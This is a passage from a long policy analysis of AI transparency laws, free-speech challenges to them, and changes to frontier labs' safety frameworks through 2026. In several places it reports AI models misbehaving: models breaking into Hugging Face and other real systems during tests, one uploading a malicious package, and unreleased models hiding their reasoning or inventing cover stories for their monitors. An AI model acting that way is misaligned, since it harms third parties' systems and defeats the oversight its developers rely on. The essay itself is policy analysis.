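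Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September, he was calling the narrower approach a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Officials who wanted to act against OpenAI turned to older laws. Fifteen state attorneys general, none from a state with a frontier AI law, wrote to the company on August 3, citing consumer protection and data privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop tests of this kind until it could show it could run them safely. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened an investigation, but Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, does not list SB 53 among the laws involved. Bonta also had a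 binding agreement with OpenAI, from its 2025 restructuring, that required an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

By early December 2026, no government appears to have fined a developer for breaking a frontier AI transparency law. This does not show that all the companies have complied. Bonta's office was still building its AI oversight program in February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The EU gained its power to impose fines only in August. California's reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are confidential, and the state's first anonymized summaries are not due until 2027.

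### The free-speech objection

A law that requires a company to publish information compels it to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so courts can strike down a transparency statute. Voluntary disclosure is more secure in this respect because the government isn't compelling it.

*Washington Post v. McManus* shows how such a challenge can succeed. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites, including newspaper sites, to publish who bought political advertisements on them and for how much, and to keep records for the state to inspect. Several newspapers sued, and in 2019 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld an order barring Maryland from enforcing the law against them.

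The court objected that Maryland had singled out political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, and had put the burden on the sites that carried the advertisements instead of the people who bought them. Candidates have good reasons to keep advertising despite a disclosure rule, but a website earns little from each political advertisement and may stop accepting them, as Google had already done in Maryland. The law also suited its purpose poorly, because Russian operatives had relied mainly on unpaid posts.

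Most of this reasoning does not apply to SB 53. The law requires an AI developer to describe its own product and conduct, and a developer is unlikely to give up selling a model to avoid writing a report. A 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, also gives governments more freedom to require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service. A Fourth Circuit decision does not bind courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

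The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is a greater threat to California's SB 53. The court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A developer could argue that whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is just as controversial. California could answer that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and requires it to summarize assessments it has actually made.

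The current court challenge concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and Bernal saw only "a distinct possibility" that it would, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Jones Walker, a law firm, stressed that the ruling did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

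xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026) in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supported California on the free-speech claim. The Knight Institute argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The appeal appears to be undecided. A victory for xAI would not strike down SB 53, but it could encourage a developer to challenge it. SB 53 would be easier to defend in one respect, because it expressly lets companies redact trade secrets.

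### What state and EU laws leave for Congress

Someone who accepts that voluntary commitments are no substitute for a law can now argue that state and EU laws make a federal one redundant. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers will follow these states' rules everywhere because they operate nationwide.

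This version of the redundancy argument is strong on content. Readers in Ohio can already see a framework that a company posts online for California, so a federal copy of SB 53 would add no new public document. Congress would have to require something more, such as nationwide audits before 2028, reports of model escapes that hurt nobody, or public information about internal use. Even some skeptics of heavy regulation see value in mandatory transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank that published Lyons's argument for self-policing, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

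Coverage is also good for public documents, because the state laws apply to companies whether or not they made voluntary commitments. Coverage is worse for confidential documents, because incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the federal government but does not have to. A federal law could require companies to send them directly to an agency such as CAISI.

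Enforcement of the state laws depends on a few officials. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only Illinois's can under SB 315. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI had no frontier AI law in their own states to enforce. A federal statute would add a national enforcer, but it would still do little to deter the largest companies if it kept California's $1 million penalty cap.

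The second version is weakest on durability. The state laws don't lapse when a company changes its mind, but the federal government is trying to displace them. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws it considers onerous. Congress could also preempt the laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to federal preemption. The EU's rules would remain in force, but they guarantee Americans access to little of what developers tell the AI Office in Brussels.

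## April 2025 to December 2026: whether commitments weakened as models grew more capable

In June 2025, Dario Amodei argued for a federal law on the grounds that AI companies might become less open as their models grew more powerful. The models have since become far more powerful, and the companies have changed their safety frameworks and what they tell the public.

### What would confirm the forecast

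The forecast concerned promises to disclose, such as publishing test results. A company that drops a promise to act, such as holding back a model until its safeguards are ready, may go on publishing as much as before. Such a case shows that competition can weaken a commitment, but it supports the forecast only indirectly.

How a promise ends also matters. If a company misses its own deadline, it has broken a promise that critics can cite. If it announces a new policy in advance, it does not break a promise, but anyone who relied on the old policy still loses it. If it deletes a promise without telling anyone, outsiders may not notice for years.

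Since California's transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, system cards no longer show what the companies would publish by choice. Better evidence comes from disclosures that no law required, such as reports of break-ins that injured nobody and test results for unreleased models.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, so the revision cannot confirm his forecast. But it shows that some commitments were already conditional. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and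 keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause weakens OpenAI's promise to act, but the second condition is a promise to disclose, so using the clause secretly would break that promise. The third condition becomes easier to meet when several companies release unsafe systems, because once one is on the market, a second may add less risk than the first did. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

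OpenAI also removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's opinions, from the framework. The company had decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. It would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described the change as turning mandatory tests into a voluntary consideration. The removal also affected disclosure, because OpenAI had promised to publish only its findings under the framework with each frontier release.

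OpenAI renewed that promise in the same announcement, one day after releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. It also added research topics, including whether models can work alone for long periods or deliberately underperform on tests.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached the top threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

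On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it had not released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

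OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company keeping an expensive promise to act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 18, OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. But a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and regulators were asking questions. OpenAI maintained that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but outsiders cannot tell how much restraint it would have shown otherwise.

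OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. The company may have had good reasons, since it is hard to specify safeguards for a model nobody has built, and the old text may not have suited Astra. But a framework requires little of a company until a model reaches a threshold, and if the company rewrites it at that point, the earlier promise gives outsiders little assurance.

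The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company's framework does not depend on the name of a team, but a company can leave a policy unchanged and have fewer people to carry it out.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It keeps a public log of the changes and its reasons for them (Anthropic, 2026). The log also records some broken commitments. In October 2024, the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the testing interval to six months, saying that longer intervals would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

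In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security commitment. It had promised stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The security safeguards were already not required to protect against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor and recorded it in the log. That same month, it put ASL-3 safeguards into operation for the first time, so it narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

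Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

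Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in the announcement. First, it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, for example, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

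The announcement did not list competition among these reasons, but the policy document did. Anthropic wrote there that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also gave Business Insider "heightened competition" as a reason. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Anthropic as seeing little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and concludes that the market's structure left the company no choice. That conclusion is too strong, since Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted the losses. But the company did describe the same pressure that Amodei and CDT had worried about in 2025.

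Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. "Broke" is probably the wrong word, because Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and it announced the change. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on, had not yet arisen. But the critics are still right that, in practice, people can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep.

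All of these framework changes were public. Anthropic supplies a marked-up comparison with most of its recent revisions, but not with version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. To find out what had been removed, readers had to compare the two texts themselves or rely on an analysis such as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, which called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

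### More disclosure in the same document

In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to disclose more. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models could do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards were working and how much risk remained. It would also describe any gap between its own measures and those it recommended for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts would review the reports, with access to all or nearly all of the unredacted text.

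Anthropic also had to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it would grade itself. The goals were "not hard commitments", but it has met several of them. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company finished on October 6, 2026, ahead of its target of January 1, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

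An April revision strengthened the reviews by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have made some of their safeguards conditional on what their rivals do. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic has promised to do more if it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same.

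In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. These reviews do not oblige the company to publish anything, but they produce records that an auditor or regulator could later ask to see.

These are the main changes to the three frameworks:

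| Date | Company | Change | Kind of promise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every six months instead of three | Act | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New thresholds for weapons and AI research | Act | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a risky system | Act | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion removed | Act and disclose | Looser |
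| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes more insiders | Act | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Act | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause dropped | Act | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports and public goals | Disclose | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Disclose | Stricter |

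Four of the five changes that loosened a framework came before Amodei's essay. The fifth was the largest, but it affected a promise to act rather than to disclose. A likely explanation is that competition would wear down a promise to pause first, because a pause can lose a company its lead, whereas a report takes some staff a few weeks. The forecast's mechanism could be real even if it has not affected disclosure.

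### Pausing without a promise

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

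The company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and these were early steps toward doing so.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic accepted a real disadvantage that no law or published policy required. This counts against the claim that competition always overrides voluntary restraint. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and outsiders know about it only because the company told them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. These evaluators could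 in principle confirm such a pause.

### What the companies disclosed without being required to

The best evidence against the forecast is a series of unflattering reports. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic faulted the models as well, when it could have blamed the error alone. It judged that they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in the four cases.

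State laws probably did not require these reports, given how narrowly California defines a critical safety incident. The timing makes them somewhat less impressive, because OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face evidently made it harder for other companies to stay silent. Anthropic discovered the evidence after that disclosure, as Axios notes, so at least some of the intrusions had gone unnoticed or unreported until Anthropic had a reason to look. British government testers reported an incident that was not among the four. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express.

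Anthropic also published more as its tests became less conclusive, the opposite of what one would expect from the forecast. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had difficulty ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

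OpenAI told the public that Astra might have a Critical capability while it was still testing the model, rather than waiting for the system card. At that point, it could say only that preliminary evaluations had not ruled the capability out. Google, by contrast, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days before it disclosed that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, 2026, announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer US standards were unaffected.

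Publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone had replaced the affected systems. Almost every proposed transparency law would allow a company to withhold them for that reason, so leaving them out is poor evidence that the company became less open. The government could also check the discovery, even though the public could not. The Record reports that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Separately, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced new limits to stop customers from using Claude to find better ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

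The American Enterprise Institute's main example in arguing that mandates are unnecessary is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos from the public. The decision was more voluntary than even Lyons claimed, because none of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy at the time covered cyberattacks. Lyons argued that developers know their own models better than a regulator could. A regulator can measure the risks of a drug's fixed chemical properties, but a language model's behavior emerges from billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of uses. This is a reasonable objection to a system of government approval, but a weaker one to a transparency law, because if only the developer knows what a model can do, everyone else depends on what the developer discloses.

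Amodei gives a reason voluntary practice might even improve. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This would raise *B*, the benefit of disclosure in the earlier inequality. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from someone with a stake in the theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters.

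### The models that stay inside

The forecast looks more accurate when unreleased models are included. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described models far more powerful than any the companies had released, which many employees no longer believed could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them.

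The sources were anonymous and some wanted development to stop, so they may have chosen the most alarming examples. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was responsible for how it used its own models.

Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would leave many current disclosure promises intact but make them much less useful. Suppose a company trains four frontier models in a year and releases all of them with system cards. The next year it trains four more, releases the two weakest with cards, and uses the other two only internally. It has kept its promise to publish a card with every release, but the public has no card for the two models most likely to be dangerous.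 Anthropic's pause on releases has a similar side effect, because it also delays the system cards that would have accompanied them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports fill part of this gap. They must cover an internal model if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if Anthropic itself judges that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. But the schedule allows a model to be in use for months before a report describes it.

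Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, roughly keeping to the six-month limit. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before using it internally. It identifies one of the two main models it assesses only as "Model 2", apparently a placeholder for an unannounced model. Although readers can't tell which product, if any, the model will become, they can follow an argument about its risks, which is more than any frontier law guarantees the public.

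OpenAI's promise to publish findings applies to "each frontier model release", so it does not cover models the company never releases. OpenAI has still disclosed facts about some unreleased models, such as Astra and those that attacked Hugging Face. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a general account of how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and discloses incidents. This helps outsiders understand the safeguards, but not how a particular model performed.

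Outsiders often learn what these models can do from announcements of their achievements. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Companies have more reason to announce such results than to publish a failed containment test of the same model. Their employees' accounts to Axios suggest that some information of this kind does not reach the public through official reports.

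### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Anthropic now has some new reasons to disclose and some new reasons not to.

As a listed company, Anthropic must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission and describe the material risks to its business. It must normally report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Investors can sue if they lose money because of a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would have considered important.

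This makes false safety claims riskier than they were under consumer law. The defense that nobody picks a chatbot because of its biological weapons tests would be weaker against shareholders, because a catastrophe or a ban on a model could destroy much of the company's value. Shareholders can also sue without waiting for a government agency to act. A 1% fall on a valuation of $1.75 trillion is $17.5 billion, or 17,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Damages would depend on who bought shares, when they bought them and what caused the fall, but they could far exceed that penalty.

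Securities law restricts silence much less than it restricts false statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over an omission unless it makes another statement misleading. A company that stops publishing safety results may therefore face less legal risk than one that publishes inaccurate results. Lawyers may also advise companies to replace precise promises with vague aspirations, which courts often consider too general for investors to rely on.

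A falling share price could make a pause more expensive, particularly for employees who own stock, but ordinary shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to change course. Fortune reported in October that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after the listing, and by December 4 its shares were about 45% above the offer price. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

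Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004, so it was already subject to these securities law duties. Google still published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card three weeks late.

### How far the forecast has held

The forecast about disclosure has so far been wrong for Anthropic, which promised and published more about severe risks in 2026 than in 2025, including findings that embarrassed it. But the wider worry behind the forecast was justified, because Anthropic withdrew its most important promise to act, citing competition. Anthropic is also an unusually favorable case, because it campaigns for mandatory transparency and would look foolish if it became secretive. Its rivals do not face that pressure equally.

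OpenAI's record is mixed. It became somewhat less transparent in 2025, judging by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2026, it disclosed Astra's dangerous capabilities early and kept its promise to slow development. It explained the Hugging Face attack, but only after the victim had announced it. Much now depends on whether the rewritten Preparedness Framework keeps the promise to publish findings, and whether OpenAI extends it to models it doesn't release.

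Google's record is the hardest to use as evidence. Its clearest lapse, the late publication of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, came before the forecast, and its framework later became broader on paper. California law now requires prompt publication, so any punctuality since January 2026 is weak evidence of what the company would do voluntarily.

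## March to December 2026: the federal bills and the positions taken on them

While AI companies were rewriting their safety frameworks in 2026, members of Congress drafted bills that would make some of the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory under federal law. A House bill introduced in March dealt only with disclosure. The leading proposals as of December would also let the government block a dangerous model.

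### H.R. 8094: disclosure rules written by the FTC

Representatives Don Beyer (D), Mike Lawler (R) and Sara Jacobs (D) introduced H.R. 8094 on March 26. The bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give the FTC a year to write rules on what companies must disclose, and the rules would apply 90 days after that. The bill might therefore require no disclosures until about 15 months after it became law.

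The bill covers any company that offers the use of a large general-purpose model, provided that the model meets at least one of four conditions:

1. it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy, consumer protection, civil rights or public health;
2. it has more than 10 million monthly users;
3. people download it more than 10 million times a month;
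4. its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it.

California's SB 53 uses only the computing threshold to decide which models it covers. The federal bill's user threshold would also cover popular products built on much smaller models, such as a companion chatbot with 12 million monthly users. The condition about dangerous tasks is the hardest to apply because it contains no number. The drafters may have deleted one, since the bill lets the FTC adjust the "number of monthly output instances" in that condition.

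The FTC's rules would have to cover the sources and size of a model's training data, the computing power behind it, its intended purposes and foreseen risks, and how the company monitors harmful incidents. Companies would also report results on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including the precautions for handling risky questions in 12 fields, which range from biological weapons and cybersecurity to hiring, loans and elections. The required disclosures do not include a safety framework.

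A company could meet some or all of these duties by putting the required information in a system card. The FTC would also post similar information on a central website in a machine-readable format, so researchers could compare models without searching each company's documents.

The bill would let companies redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, as long as they identified and briefly justified each redaction. It does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction, although SB 53 does. Beyer said the sponsors did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The bill would require only summaries and broad descriptions of training data.

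The bill exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term. Many developers let anyone download a model's weights but keep the training data private. If such a model qualified, a company could avoid the disclosures by releasing its weights. The bill's separate threshold for downloads suggests that such a model would not qualify, since the threshold would otherwise cover very little.

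The FTC would enforce its rules under its existing powers, and the bill creates no new penalties, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. Under those powers, companies that knowingly break an FTC rule can face civil penalties, which were set at a little over $50,000 per violation in 2025. The amount is small, but the bill would make it easier for the FTC to act against a company that stops publishing, because the agency would not have to prove that a broken promise was likely to mislead consumers, and the company could not end its duty by openly withdrawing the promise.

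H.R. 8094 has no preemption clause, so the FTC's rules would add to state requirements. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and a second Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick, became a cosponsor a week after its introduction. It does not appear to have reached the House floor.

### Support for H.R. 8094 and objections to it

Miranda Bogen of CDT treated the bill's overlap with existing practice as a point in its favor. She told Bloomberg Government that the bill would clarify and standardize what companies such as OpenAI and Google already do.

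If one developer reports that its model answered 60% of the questions on its own biology test correctly, and another reports 75% on a different test, a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Shared benchmarks would allow some comparisons, but a benchmark can become useless once most models pass it. The FTC would review its rules once a year, but Anthropic had warned in 2025 that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

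TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, said its members support federal transparency rules that foster public trust and speed up innovation. That statement endorsed a federal rule in general. The industry mainly wants one to replace several state standards with a single one, and H.R. 8094 would not do that.

Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, thought companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of rules written by the FTC, which critics accuse of politicization. There are some grounds for this worry, because the bill lists the subjects the rules must cover without limiting the FTC to them. A hostile commission could also use the disclosures about elections to pressure a company whose model gave answers the commission disliked.

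The FTC would still have to publish a draft of its rules, take public comments and defend them in court if sued. Congress could reduce the agency's discretion by specifying the required disclosures in the statute, as California did, but it would then have to amend the law whenever testing methods changed. Chilson's objection is about who should write the rules, so a supporter of mandatory disclosure could accept it and choose another agency.

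Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, thought the bill was less about transparency than about creating "further avenues for litigation". The bill gives individuals no new right to sue. But a published summary of training data could help an author show that a company had used their books, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already face copyright suits. The sponsors' press release, archived by Capitol Releases, described the information as useful for "artists and creators". Levine's objection is stronger against the disclosures about data than against those about safety tests. Congress could address much of it by leaving out training data, as the later FRONTIER Act did.

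The bill has no revenue threshold, so it could also burden small firms. For example, a 20-person startup might build a tutoring app on another developer's model and reach 11 million monthly users. It would only have to link to the original developer's disclosures and report its own significant changes. It would also get a template, meetings with an FTC specialist and three months without penalties. Its costs would be modest, but a startup that had trained its own model would have to disclose much more.

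### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered many subjects besides model safety, including advance notice of layoffs caused by AI. Its rules for frontier developers largely followed the state laws on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists some important differences. The draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so a laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could train an extremely capable model and have no obligations under the draft. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require that anyone suffer harm, so an escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might have counted. However,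 the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer, which California includes.

Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) every six months. The IVO, a federally licensed private auditor with access to unredacted documents, would check whether the developer had followed the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. Checking adequacy goes beyond disclosure, because a company can comply with a pure transparency law by accurately describing poor safeguards. The US attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

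The bipartisan draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that a federal version would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce it.

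The draft would have provided no equivalent replacement for two other California laws. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, identifies them as AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, which requires larger AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have developed voluntary standards in place of the watermark requirement, so a legal duty would have become a voluntary practice again. Trahan's office defended removing AB 2013 by pointing out that it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories.

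The draft's new federal duties on disclosure and audits would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper. If Congress had passed the draft in 2026, they would have ended in 2029 unless it renewed them. The duties would therefore have given limited protection against the risk that companies will withdraw their disclosures as models improve.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors had described the draft as a starting point, and in July they turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill.

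### June 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more than disclosure

Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law in July 2025. In April 2026, it announced that it was withholding its Mythos model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months. In June, Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer enough.

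OpenAI published its own federal plan the same month. It would require testing by CAISI but would not let the agency block a release. Developers would be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The plan went well beyond the purely voluntary partnership the company had proposed in March 2025.

The plan left important details open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the plan, pointed out that mandatory testing would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questioned the plan's reliance on private assessors, an industry that did not yet exist. With only about five frontier laboratories to examine, the government might do the work faster and more independently. Liability would give the other duties consequences, but the plan stated it only as a general principle.

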